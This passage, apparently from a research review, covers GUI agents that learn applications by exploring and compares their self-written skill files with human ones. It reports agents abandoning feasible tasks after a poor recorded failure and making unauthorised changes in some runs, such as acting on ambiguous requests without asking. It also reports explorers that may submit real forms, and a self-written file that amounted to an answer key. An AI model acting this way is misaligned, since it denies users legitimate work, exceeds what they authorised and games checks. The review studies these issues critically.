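1. It takes the newest entry, resets the environment and replays the stored actions.
2. It tries the next control in the plan.
3. The feedback module compares the screenshots from before and after, and decides whether the action led to further options, completed a function or failed.
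4. If there are further options, the agent adds an entry for each. If it has completed a function, it saves the procedure with a note on when to use it. If it has failed, it tries again with advice from the feedback module. After four failed attempts, it saves a record of the failure.

The feedback module has to distinguish a bad plan from bad execution. If the agent clicks Bold without selecting any text, nothing happens, and the plan is at fault because it should have included the selection. If the plan was right but the agent selected the wrong words, the agent needs a better way to select text. A click can also be correct when the screen stays the same, for example if the panel it opens was already open.

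Taking the newest entry first makes the search depth-first, whereas a breadth-first search would look into every menu before going deeper into any. Liu and colleagues chose depth-first search because the agent completes some procedures early and can use them even if the exploration stops halfway.

After the search, the agent invents longer tasks that combine the functions it has found, and adds procedures for these too. Some actions, such as tracing the outline of an object in a photograph, are too delicate for it to work out, so the researchers supplied a small library of techniques. One technique gets the outline from a separate image model and clicks along it. When a step fails, the agent can try a technique from the library, and it keeps those that work.

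### Results by application

Liu and colleagues wrote 113 test tasks. Some require long sequences of steps in GIMP or LibreOffice, and others require precise mouse work in the same programs. The rest use the charting website Tableau Public or MiniWord, a text editor that the team built with an unusual layout. The models had probably seen little of either interface in training. Every agent could take up to 30 steps per task, and the longest task takes a person 14 steps.

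The table compares OSExpert with its underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and with whichever of five existing agents did best on each group of tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B is one of the five, and it also did the exploring.

| Task group | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B alone | Best existing agent | OSExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, GIMP | 6 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Long tasks, LibreOffice | 24 | 0% | 8% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar interface, Tableau | 20 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
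| Unfamiliar interface, MiniWord | 30 | 0% | 6% | 37% |
| Precise actions, GIMP | 14 | 7% | 7% | 28% |
| Precise actions, LibreOffice | 19 | 10% | 10% | 26% |

These percentages correspond to 34 completed tasks for OSExpert and 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B alone, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But besides its own notes, OSExpert had the library of techniques, which people had supplied. Without the library, it completed only 4 of the 33 precise tasks, compared with 9 with the library and 3 for the model alone, so nearly all of the gain on those tasks came from the library. On the long tasks and unfamiliar interfaces, most of the gain remained without the library, so the agent did benefit there from what it had learned by exploring.

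A company should probably expect smaller gains than these experiments showed, because the researchers limited the exploration of GIMP and LibreOffice to the parts most relevant to the test tasks. They also designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses in existing agents, the newest of which used GPT-5.

On ordinary OSWorld tasks in the same programs, exploration hardly helped. The published rates are consistent with 57 of 143 tasks completed after exploration and 54 without it. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent with only a few retries can rarely get beyond what its model already knows, so the procedures mainly stop mistakes from accumulating in longer tasks. Skill files and tutorials also tended to help less with programs the models already knew.

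When GPT-5 directed the exploration instead of Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were almost identical. The small model may have been limited more by how well it could follow the procedures than by their quality.

### Knowing when to give up

When a user's request matches a recorded failure, OSExpert reports an error instead of using up its 30 steps. The agent averaged about 35 seconds per task with this check and 81 seconds without it, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Qwen3-VL-8B alone took 134 seconds, and people who had practised the tasks took 26.

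These averages make an agent that gives up look better than it is, because a quick failure lowers them as much as a quick success. Liu and colleagues report the times without the check but not the success rates, so it is unclear how many feasible tasks the agent abandoned. They acknowledge that a recorded failure may come from a poor attempt rather than a real limit. If a pop-up covered the "Attach receipt" button while the agent explored the expense application, the agent might refuse every claim with a receipt until someone repeated the search.

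Still, an early refusal is useful to someone who can then do the task by hand. A human demonstration can't provide the same information, because a person's success is little evidence that the agent can do the task. In one of the tutorial experiments, an agent had correct instructions for selecting text by dragging but failed twice. If it had practised dragging beforehand, it might have had a note to use another method.

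### The cost of coverage

OSExpert visited 415 states in MiniWord, 721 in the selected parts of GIMP and 210 in LibreOffice's word processor. With GPT-5, exploration cost about $20 to $50 per environment. If the smaller explorations were the cheaper ones, each state cost roughly 7 to 10 cents.

Liu and colleagues describe the amount of exploration needed as proportional to the number of functions multiplied by the number of steps needed to reach each one. The number of functions can grow very quickly with depth. If every screen offers ten new controls, there are 1,110 states within three clicks and 11,110 within four. The researchers acknowledge that a search with a limited budget can miss rare or deeply nested functions. They have not solved the problem of exploring programs with hundreds of tools, changing layouts or frequent updates.

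*GURU* ran a much larger search, using 1,024 computing nodes to expand its map of the visualisation program ParaView from 1,261 states to 17,823. At OSExpert's prices, mapping that many states would cost between $1,200 and $1,800, although the two systems may not count states in the same way. A company could afford that for a program that all its staff use, but it might have to pay again after each major update.

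Other systems save money by choosing what to explore. *SkillHarness* (2026) compares keywords from its existing skills with those of possible new tasks, and favours functions it hasn't covered. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), the agent explores in fixed patterns, such as getting an overview of the app or going through its settings. It keeps at most eight verified skills per summary and lists blocked or incomplete procedures separately as gaps.

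### Exploring from a list of screens

Android developers declare each app's screens in a manifest file, under names such as "PaymentActivity", so the file is a partial list of what an agent could find by exploring. In *GUI-explorer*, Xie, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o this list and the current screenshot, and asked it for practice tasks. For a music player whose manifest included "DriveModeActivity", one task was to open the settings and turn on Drive Mode.

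The agent spends up to 30 steps on each task, then proposes further tasks from the screen where it ended up. The settings allowed ten new tasks from each such screen, to a depth of five levels. A full tree would contain over 100,000 tasks per app, so the exploration must have stopped far earlier. It produced about 1,300 notes on 46 apps, or about 28 per app.

The practice tasks don't have to succeed. Whenever an action changes the screen, GPT-4o compares the screenshots and writes down what the control seems to do. The system stores this note with a small picture of the control. During later tasks, the agent retrieves notes for controls that look like those on its screen, and GPT-4o ranks them by relevance. Each step takes an average of 66 seconds, including 28 for the ranking.

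GUI-explorer completed 53.7% of the hardest English single-app tasks in SPA-Bench, a benchmark of popular phone apps. The next best agent, M3A, which doesn't explore, completed 42.0%. The paper reports this 11.7-point difference as a relative improvement of 28.1%. On AndroidWorld, GUI-explorer scored 47.4%, compared with 44.8% for Aria-UI and 40.5% for M3A.

All of these agents used GPT-4o, but they differ too much in other ways for the ranking to measure the value of exploring. AppAgent, which does explore, scored only 14.0% on SPA-Bench and 14.9% on AndroidWorld. Removing only the notes from GUI-explorer is a better test, and it lowered the agent's success rate on SPA-Bench by 12.2 points. With notes from exploring AndroidWorld's apps instead, the agent still scored 4.3 points higher than with no notes. About a third of the benefit therefore seems to come from general knowledge of phone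 apps, which the agent doesn't have to relearn for each app.

The list of screens may also have helped. On tasks in two apps, the agent completed 16.7% without exploration, 22.2% after exploring from screenshots alone and 33.3% after exploring with the manifest. These rates are consistent with 3, 4 and 6 tasks out of 18, so the evidence is weak. Xie and colleagues point out that the method doesn't transfer directly to websites or desktop programs, because it relies on Android's manifest.

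Even after exploration, the agent missed things. In one task, it looked for the Booking.com app's currency setting under "Preferences" until it ran out of steps, but the setting was under "Payment details". In a dictionary app, it didn't recognise that a solid icon meant the word was already saved, so it clicked the icon and removed the word.

### Testing a procedure before reuse

An exploring agent can see the result of a click and still misunderstand it. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 500 controls from 43 apps. It got 18.2% wrong from a single screenshot, and 13.4% wrong when it could also see the screen after someone had used the control. Seeing the result therefore removed only about a quarter of the errors, and an exploring agent may get roughly one in seven of its own notes wrong. The true share could be lower, because the test checked for particular keywords and may have rejected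 some correct descriptions.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by having the agent write its skills as short programs that it can run and test. The agent looks at a website and proposes a skill it doesn't have yet, starting with simple ones. It then practises the skill while a model judges whether it has succeeded. After a success, GPT-4o turns the actions into a Python function that operates the browser. The system runs the function with invented inputs and corrects it if it fails.

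On the medical website Drugs.com, for instance, the agent wrote a function that identifies a pill from its imprint, colour and shape. An early version failed because the page had more than one matching search button. The agent made the reference to the button more specific and recorded the problem in the function's notes. Later functions can call earlier ones, such as one that closes a pop-up before applying search filters.

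Zheng and colleagues gave the agent 160 rounds of practice or testing on each website. On WebArena's 812 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%, with gains on all five sites. The success rate of the weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.2% to 14.1% when it used the functions GPT-4o had written. A company could therefore pay for exploration with an expensive model and use a cheaper one for everyday work.

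The team also tested 57 tasks on four live websites and instructed the agent to avoid risky actions while exploring. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, which is consistent with an increase from 23 to 32 completed tasks. The exact paired p-value is between 0.004 and 0.11, depending on which tasks the agent completed in both conditions. On the car website, the functions brought the agent to the right page in four of nine tasks, but it made mistakes in the final steps and its success rate didn't change.

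Zheng and colleagues include one comparison with human teaching. SteP, an agent that uses workflows written by people, scored 33.0% on WebArena, 3.2 points more than the agent with self-taught skills. SteP did better on three sites and worse on two. Because SteP is a different agent and learned from written workflows instead of recorded demonstrations, this comparison can't show which source of knowledge is better.

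A function can pass its tests because the agent that wrote it also chose the inputs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a more independent check. NorthCUA explores when ordinary attempts at a difficult task have failed, and a model writes what the system learned into a skill. The system then freezes the text and gives it to a separate agent, which must follow the instructions and check the result. If this trial fails, the system explores further and revises the skill. If it succeeds, the skill becomes available for new attempts and for later tasks that meet its conditions. The skill's record also lists known failures.

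Suppose the task is to export a report as a searchable PDF. One export setting produces a file that looks right but stores each page as an image. The explorer may find a better setting, but its instructions could leave out a step it completed earlier. The separate agent hasn't completed that step, so searching its PDF for a phrase from the report can reveal the omission.

In a recorded case, NorthCUA had to build a sales dashboard in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program with vertical columns and particular colours. The first attempt used a setting called "Vertical", which produced horizontal bars. The agent corrected this but left the default colours, so the result failed the final check. The revised skill stated that "Vertical" must be off and explained how to set and check the colours. A new attempt with this skill passed all 26 checks. One case can't show how often the extra trial catches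 a mistake. The system also had detailed checks that identified its errors, and an agent exploring a company's own application would usually lack such checks.

### Exploring during the task

Some properties of an interface change each time, so an agent has to discover them while it works. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) introduces six short tasks to study this. In one, ten identical items hide different messages, and the agent must move the cursor over them to find and click the right one. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded with an ordinary cursor. It succeeded 56% of the time when the cursor stayed in the centre and the scene moved instead, by an unknown multiple of the agent's movement.

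Another task asks the agent to drag an object into a matching outline. In the harder version, a commanded movement Δu moves the object by

Δp = g · Δu

where the multiplier g changes from one attempt to the next. If the agent asks for 100 pixels and the object moves 50, g is 0.5, so another 200 pixels requires a command of 400. One small trial is enough to work this out, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 2% of attempts. Agents often pressed or released the mouse button before checking what their last movement had done.

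Lu and colleagues then added two sentences to the instructions. One told GPT-6 Astra to explore the environment before trying to solve the task, and the other told it that the environment was egocentric, meaning that the model's movements shift its view. On the same 50 examples of each task, the model's success rate rose from 56% to 82% when finding the message and from 2% to 22% when dragging. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of at most 0.03 regardless of how many examples the model solved both with and without the added sentences.

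The experiment didn't test the two sentences separately. The second reveals part of what the model was supposed to discover by exploring, so the gains can't be credited to exploration alone. The gains do show that a strong model may fail to explore on its own even when a brief prompt would help.

A recorded drag wouldn't give the agent the right value of g, but demonstrations can teach it how to find that value. Lu and colleagues wrote scripts that move a little, check the result and adjust, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the recorded attempts. The model reached 41.3% on the harder dragging task, and 92.0% after further practice by trial and error. When the training examples showed one movement instead of the scripts' usual several, the model reached only 12.0% before the trial-and-error practice. Most office software behaves more predictably than these tasks, so a company would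 have less need for this kind of training.

### What one recording leaves out

The advantage of exploration is that it covers more of a program. The OSWorld recordings in *Work2Skill* average 35 actions, while OSExpert visited 721 states in parts of GIMP. In principle, 21 recordings without any overlap could visit as many states in 28 minutes. The main obstacle is that recordings of the same program overlap heavily, and employees record the tasks they know. They are unlikely to open a dialog that nobody in the office uses, and *VISUALSKILL* notes that manuals tend to omit such dialogs too.

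Good demonstrations avoid errors, so the agent doesn't see what errors look like. For example, an employee who always attaches a receipt never triggers the expense application's missing-receipt warning. An agent exploring on its own can learn the warning's wording and which field it refers to by leaving the receipt field empty.

This kind of knowledge helps on the benchmarks in these experiments. Like *Work2Skill*'s tasks, most of the benchmark tasks don't depend on unwritten rules such as the one on taxi fares, which exploration can't discover. At least ten people worked on both *Work2Skill* and NorthCUA, so one group already has both the recordings and an exploration method it could compare with them.

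## Tests of the documentation that agents and people write

An agent that learns from a recording, a manual or its own clicking usually ends up with a text that it reads later. Several experiments test such texts by giving the same agent different ones, or none. Most compare texts written by people with texts written by models, which isn't the same as comparing demonstrations with exploration.

### Accuracy, coverage and effect

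Documentation quality has three parts: accuracy (the share of a file's statements that are true of the current version of the application), coverage (the share of the necessary controls, steps and rules that it includes) and the file's effect on the success rate:

Δ = success rate with the file − success rate of the no-documentation baseline

This effect can be negative, because an agent without a file still guesses from labels and general knowledge, and a file replaces some of those guesses. Suppose a task depends on one choice. The agent gets it right with probability *b* on its own, the file's advice is right with probability *a*, and the agent always follows the advice. Then

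Δ = a − b

In one of the exploration experiments, GPT-4o misdescribed about 13% of controls even after seeing what they did. Notes with that error rate (*a* = 0.87) would raise the accuracy of a weak agent that guesses right 60% of the time by 27 points, but lower the accuracy of a strong agent that guesses right 95% of the time by 8 points. Real agents don't follow every line of the notes, so both effects should be smaller.

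Even a completely accurate file can do harm, for example by leading the agent to a slower or more fragile method than it would have chosen without the file.

### Curated and self-written files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skill files on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science, office work and software engineering. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. The agents type commands into a terminal instead of using a graphical interface, and a script checks the result. The main experiment covers 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Each configuration is run on every task three times with curated skill files and three times without them.

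The curated files came from public collections or from the contributors' own experience. People chose and checked the files but may not have written every line. Each file had to explain how to handle a class of problems, and an automatic check rejected files that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output. The agent initially saw only each file's name and description, and decided whether to open it.

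Curated files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, the agent has to identify flood risks from river measurements. The file for this task named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

For three configurations, the researchers added a condition with self-written skill files. In the first session, the agent reads the task, inspects its environment and writes skill files for that type of task, but is told not to solve it. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with those files but without the first agent's reasoning.

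| Configuration | No files | Self-written files | Curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In the later version of *SkillsBench*, with 87 tasks and 18 configurations, curated files raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written files lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), quotes an earlier version's figures of +16.2 points for curated files and −1.3 for self-written ones. The average curated gain has hardly changed (it is now +16.6), but the loss from self-written files is much larger, possibly because the procedure changed. The software on which the benchmark was first built couldn't separate writing and solving into two sessions.

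The choice of tasks favoured curated files. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skill files, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. The files were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available files. The task selection probably also put self-written files at a disadvantage, because a model can't write down knowledge it lacks, such as which distribution hydrologists use.

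### Why the self-written files did badly

Li and colleagues examined runs where the conditions differed most. In ten of the twelve with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the self-written files. This makes the loss hard to interpret, because the contents of an unopened file can't have misled the agent. Missing runs may explain a little of the loss. Gemini CLI was missing 8 of its 261 runs with self-written files, which would account for 3 points if they all counted as failures. The experiment is good evidence that self-written files didn't help, but much weaker evidence that their contents lowered scores by 8 to 12 points.

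With Claude Code, writing the files sometimes left too little room for the task. In one run, the first agent produced a correct 3D model but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The log ends before the agent finished writing the skill file.

Other files stated errors as fact. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written file stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The second agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated file warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days later, however, the maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

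The clearest success for self-written files was misleading because the file was practically an answer key. The task was to fix a web page whose layout jumped around, and the first agent had listed the faulty components and the items that the checker would inspect. That list would be of little use for any other page.

Curated files lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these files prescribed a complicated procedure when a simple one would do, and others directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Success rates rose by an average of only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documentation, compared with 21.5 points on tasks with files of standard length. But these are different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

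### Notes from exploring phone apps

*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (September 2026) contains the closest test for agents that operate a screen. The paper is mainly about DroidTool, a system that writes small programs to read and change an app's data. For comparison, the team also gave the agent skill files based on the agent's own exploration.

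In each app, the agent does the overview and settings exercises described earlier and a third in which it creates, edits and deletes an item, such as a note. Gemini 3.5 Flash turns the records into a guide to the app. The guide goes directly into the agent's instructions, so the agent can't overlook it as the agents in *SkillsBench* did.

On 335 tasks in 29 apps, the average success rate was 71.4% with these guides and 74.7% without them. The standard deviations over three runs were 3.3 and 0.6 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +5 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. But the average was lower with the guides on all three benchmarks, and the agent took slightly more steps (8.3 instead of 8.1), so a large benefit from the guides is unlikely.

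Two things could explain this. The model already completed three quarters of the tasks alone, so *b* was high, and three exercises can't cover most of an app's functions. A depth-first search of an unfamiliar program might produce more useful notes, as it did for *OSExpert*.

DroidTool itself reached 79.2%. It tests its programs in a running emulator and repairs those that fail, a check that the guides lacked. But it also starts from documents in which human experts describe how each app stores its data, so exploration alone did not produce this result.

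### Files that agents test and revise

Self-written files do much better when the agent can try them out. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a model improves a skill file over several rounds. It runs the task with the current file, studies where the attempt went wrong, then writes and tests one or two new versions. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the model's reasoning, can reject versions that change nothing of substance or that the agent never opens. The model can write up to four new versions per task, then picks the best version. It does this work by following another skill file, which it has improved in the same way.

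The test used 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, the Codex harness and GPT-6 Luna, with five attempts per task.

| Files | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without revision | 42.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Revised with *Skill∞* | 60.7% |

The revised files reached 55.9% without the improvements to the model's own working instructions, so testing and revising made the automatic files about as good as the curated ones. The improved instructions added another 5 points.

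Most of the revised files' lead over curated files comes from the five mathematics tasks, where they scored 92% to the curated files' 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the revised files led by only about 1 point. Curated files did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. In office work, both kinds scored 70.0%, slightly above the 68.6% scored without files.

The revising model also had information that the curators were not allowed to put in their files. It could read the checking scripts and reference solutions of its training tasks, and Tao and colleagues don't specify how those tasks differ from the test tasks. In one example, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and it failed every test attempt with the original file. The revising model took the rule for grouping the parts from the reference solution and added a script that applied it. The agent then succeeded in all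 five attempts. A company that wants documentation for its expense application has no reference solution, and usually no checking script. NorthCUA's approach of having a separate agent try each skill would be easier to copy, but someone still has to judge whether that agent succeeded.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests a GPT-5.5 agent that writes files from its earlier attempts and can test and repair them before use. On 75 *SkillsBench* tasks, the agent scored 47.0% without files, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones. The gap between its own files and human-written ones was wider on *SkillLearnBench*, where the scores were 43%, 48% and 72%, respectively.

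The agent produced usable files for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero. On the 47 tasks, the agent scored 85.2% with its own files and 81.2% with the human ones. This doesn't show that the agent writes better documentation and only needs to write more of it, because it had no successful attempts to write up on the other 28 tasks. The published averages imply that it scored essentially zero on them without files. With human files, it scored about 24% on those same tasks.

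The agent's files made it more reliable at tasks it could sometimes do already, while the human files also helped with tasks it couldn't do at all. About two thirds of the total gain from human files came from those 28 tasks.

One task that appears in both studies, creating a controller that keeps a car at a safe speed and distance, suggests that making an agent more reliable can be worthwhile. In *SkillsBench*, the curated files lowered the average success rate by 5.6 points, apparently because they favoured more elaborate methods. The *MUSE-Autoskill* agent succeeded in two of five attempts without files. It then wrote down the control equation, tuning tips and the required file format, and succeeded every time. However, the agent was tested on the same task it had learned from, so the result doesn't show whether the file would help with a different controller.

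### What the writers had to go on

The terms "curated" and "self-written" describe who wrote the documentation, not whether its knowledge came from demonstrations or exploration. The *SkillsBench* curators contributed their expertise as text, and nobody recorded them at work. A recording of a hydrologist filling in a form might contain no mention of the distribution. In *Work2Skill*, a model writes every file, but the knowledge comes from a recording of a person.

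The agent that wrote the files in *SkillsBench* could inspect the environment but was told not to attempt the task, so it mostly wrote down what it already believed and didn't explore in the usual sense. The DroidTool guides came from brief exploration without a reliable check, the *MUSE-Autoskill* files from whole attempts at the task, and the *Skill∞* files from repeated attempts with detailed feedback. Results improved roughly in that order. The amount of feedback seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the files, though the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

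In an expense application, feedback could correct a false note about the attachment button, because the agent would see the upload fail. Feedback could supply the taxi rule only if somebody had already written the rule into the checker, and that person could put it in the skill file instead. AppAgent's results are consistent with this, since its hand-written document did better than its notes from either exploration or demonstrations.

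### Outdated and noisy notes

Even a good file becomes less accurate when the application changes. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, published in September 2026, compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of 176 tasks still had exactly the same steps. In the others, the new version added or removed steps, moved the starting point, or renamed a control. Three models trained to operate apps did noticeably worse on the new versions, even with routes that had been correct for the old ones.

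An application update, such as one that moves the receipt field, makes an employee's recorded walkthrough as outdated as the agent's exploration notes. The agent can replace its notes by exploring again overnight, but a new recording takes an employee's time.

Because notes will be flawed, the researchers' system, SAGE, trains the agent to judge them. SAGE first explores apps and maps their screens, spending most of its effort on menus and functions, little on long lists of similar items and none on advertisements. It reached the screens needed for 74% of the subtasks in three benchmarks, compared with 57% for the best earlier explorer that the team tested. A model then turns paths through the map into tasks with written routes.

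Next, SAGE damages some of these routes on purpose. It deletes steps, inserts irrelevant ones, replaces the ending with one that leads elsewhere, or substitutes a route to a different goal. It also rewords some routes without changing their meaning. Because the system knows what it did to each route, it can label it "follow", "partial" or "ignore" without human help. The agent learns to state this judgement before it acts:

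p(a) = Σ p(r) · p(a | r)

Here *a* is the next action, *r* is one of the three judgements, and the sum runs over all three. Both probabilities also depend on the goal, the current screen, the earlier steps and the route. To make the judgement, the agent checks whether the route serves the same goal and fits what has happened so far, and whether the current screen supports the next step.

The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Qwen3-VL-8B's share of correct next actions when it receives a route. Ordinary training taught the model the right actions without showing it any routes.

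| Route | Right judgement | Ordinary training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follow | +13.1 | +20.4 |
| Reworded | Follow | +4.9 | +15.5 |
| Irrelevant steps added | Partial | +3.7 | +11.8 |
| Steps missing | Partial | −1.6 | +9.0 |
| Wrong ending | Partial | −3.7 | +8.2 |
| Different goal | Ignore | −1.6 | +6.1 |

Surprisingly, even a route to the wrong goal helps. It may still contain useful information, since it comes from the same map of the same app. But SAGE's model always had a route during training, so it may also do unusually badly without one. Each figure is relative to the same model without a route, so a low baseline would make all of SAGE's gains look larger.

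A further comparison measures the effect of the three labels. Across five models and three datasets, routes added an average of 3.1 points before any further training and 3.3 after ordinary training. Training with routes and written reasoning raised the average gain to 5.6 points, and adding the labels raised it to 7.9. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having the agent commit to a judgement, as well as from practice with flawed routes.

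The researchers also had two models complete 144 whole tasks in running apps, with a mixture of good and damaged routes. After ordinary training, the routes lowered both models' success rates on all three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 10.3 points. With SAGE, the routes raised success rates by 0.3 to 7.7 points on two benchmarks but still lowered them on AndroidWorld, by 2.6 points for one model and 1.7 for the other. The drop on AndroidWorld may be partly because the tasks didn't always start from the state in which the explorer had found the route, which is also a problem with real notes.

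Companies that can't retrain their model could still put the application's version and the date in each skill file, and describe what the agent should see before each important click. If the file describes Submit as below the receipt field and the agent finds it at the top of the page, the agent has a reason to stop and check. The SAGE experiments don't test whether written warnings like these would work as well as training.

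## Evidence on harm done while learning

Nobody seems to have published a count of what agents change, send or delete while they explore an application. The 58% chance, calculated earlier, that random clicking hits an irreversible control is based on an invented example.

Researchers have measured how often agents cause side effects when they carry out ordinary tasks after learning, and how learning changes their readiness to refuse harmful requests. Neither measurement can substitute for the missing one, of the harm agents do while learning. An agent could send a manager ten invented expense claims while learning and then cause no side effects in its ordinary work. Another could learn in an isolated copy of the application, where it can't disturb anyone, and afterwards follow harmful instructions that it would once have refused.

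### Precautions without counts

Papers on exploration often describe precautions. The table covers four systems from earlier sections and *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model explored 20 websites to produce training data for a smaller model.

| System | Where it explored | Resets or test accounts | Restrictions | What it records about its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
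| AppAgent | Phone apps such as Gmail and Telegram | Unclear | Unclear | What each control seems to do |
| OSExpert | GIMP, LibreOffice, Tableau Public and MiniWord | Restart before every branch, with template files | None in the published search algorithm | Intermediate step, finished function or error |
| SkillWeaver | Five sandboxed websites and four live ones | Sandbox for five sites, unclear for the live ones | Instruction to avoid risky actions on live sites | Whether the practice task succeeded |
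| NNetNav | Five self-hosted websites and 15 live ones | No logging in on live sites | No content submission on live sites, at most ten agents at once, half-second pauses | What changed on the page, and what instruction the actions could fit |
| SAGE | Popular apps on real Android phones | Test accounts on controlled devices | No means of bypassing logins or payments, advertisements skipped | Which screen each action leads to |

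None of the five papers appears to report how many side effects its system caused, although every system checks the results of its actions. In the search by Liu and colleagues, a click on Submit would count as a finished function regardless of who received the e-mail. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025), which clicks untried buttons at random, also compares the interface before and after each action, but it looks for new elements, error messages and clicks that did nothing. Counting lasting changes would take some extra work because many don't show on the screen.

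Researchers also tend to judge exploring agents by how much they find. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) introduces a benchmark for exploration itself, to encourage agents that explore more efficiently. If agents are judged only by how much they find, one that presses Submit early and sees the next page sooner does better than one that holds back.

Murty and colleagues are the most explicit about the risks of using live websites, which they say include website overload and unintended interactions. They advise anyone who uses their method to monitor the agents closely. They ran no more than ten agents at once, left half a second between actions, and did not allow agents to log in or submit content. On live sites, they instruct the model to stop when it reaches buttons such as "Sign up", "Enroll" or "Sign in", without clicking them, so that a person can take over.

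Those instructions contain no explicit rule against submitting content. The ban on logging in has the same effect on many sites, such as GitHub, where commenting on an issue requires an account. It wouldn't prevent the system from submitting a contact form that accepts messages from anyone. After exploring, the system also attempted each task two more times and kept the best attempt. For the roughly 5,600 recorded tasks from live sites, this meant about 11,000 more attempts, and the published instructions for these don't include the rules on signing in. Other software may have blocked such actions, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts came close to one.

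NNetNav saves time by ending unpromising exploration early, which could also steer it towards actions with consequences. Each run lasts up to 40 actions. After every four, a model generates an instruction that the actions so far could be carrying out, and the run ends if they don't amount to a sensible task. In the expense application, an agent that opened random menus would soon have to stop, while one that filled in a claim could continue all the way to Submit because filing a claim is a sensible task.

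On live websites, SkillWeaver relies on the model to recognise risky actions. Zheng and colleagues also test each new function, which adds another risk because testing a function that sends a contact form means sending one filled with invented text.

*Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, which presents the SAGE system, warns that wrong actions can cause unintended changes in an app, especially outside controlled research settings. The study used test accounts, which protect real users' data, but a message from a test account can still reach a real person, and a review posted from one is still public. When SAGE can't get back to an earlier screen, it looks for another route and restarts the app if there isn't one. Restarting returns the app to its opening screen but wouldn't restore a deleted item.

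SAGE took at least 600 steps in each of 20 apps, or 12,000 in total. If the researchers had checked every step and found no lasting change, they could have put the rate of such changes below about 1 in 4,000 steps with 95% confidence, assuming independent steps. Without that check, we can't estimate the rate from the number of steps. The precautions don't help us estimate it either. A ban on logging in may have prevented thousands of unwanted actions or none, and researchers might impose it because harm is common or because one rare accident would be embarrassing.

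Such a ban is also of little use to a company whose expense application requires a login. The agent has to sign in before it can learn anything, and most of the functions worth learning change something.

### Exploring in the middle of a real task

A test account doesn't help when the agent explores on the user's own device. *MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores while the phone waits for its model to choose an action. On a Samsung Galaxy S24, a small vision model takes about 40 seconds to choose, while a tap takes one or two. The system taps promising parts of the screen, notes where they lead, and returns to the original screen before the model's chosen action is carried out. The notes help the model with its next decision. This reduced both the number of steps and the total time by about 23%.

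The system ranks buttons by how closely their text matches the user's request. If the user asks the agent to submit a taxi claim, Submit could easily rank near the top, and the system might press it before the amount is right. If going back fails, the system has a fallback for restoring the original screen, but the data behind that screen can still be different.

### Side effects in ordinary work

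Researchers have measured how often agents make unauthorised changes when they are working rather than learning. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 tasks with e-mail, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specify which changes the user has authorised, and a program compares these with the changes the agent made. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a success rate alone would not reveal these cases. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible to people outside the workspace.

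Much of the problem came from unclear requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but two emails have that subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks they changed something without asking first. They made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of the other tasks. For example, one agent answered a customer's email and also commented on a linked internal ticket. The overall rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These agents used software tools instead of a screen, so they couldn't cause harm by clicking in the wrong place.

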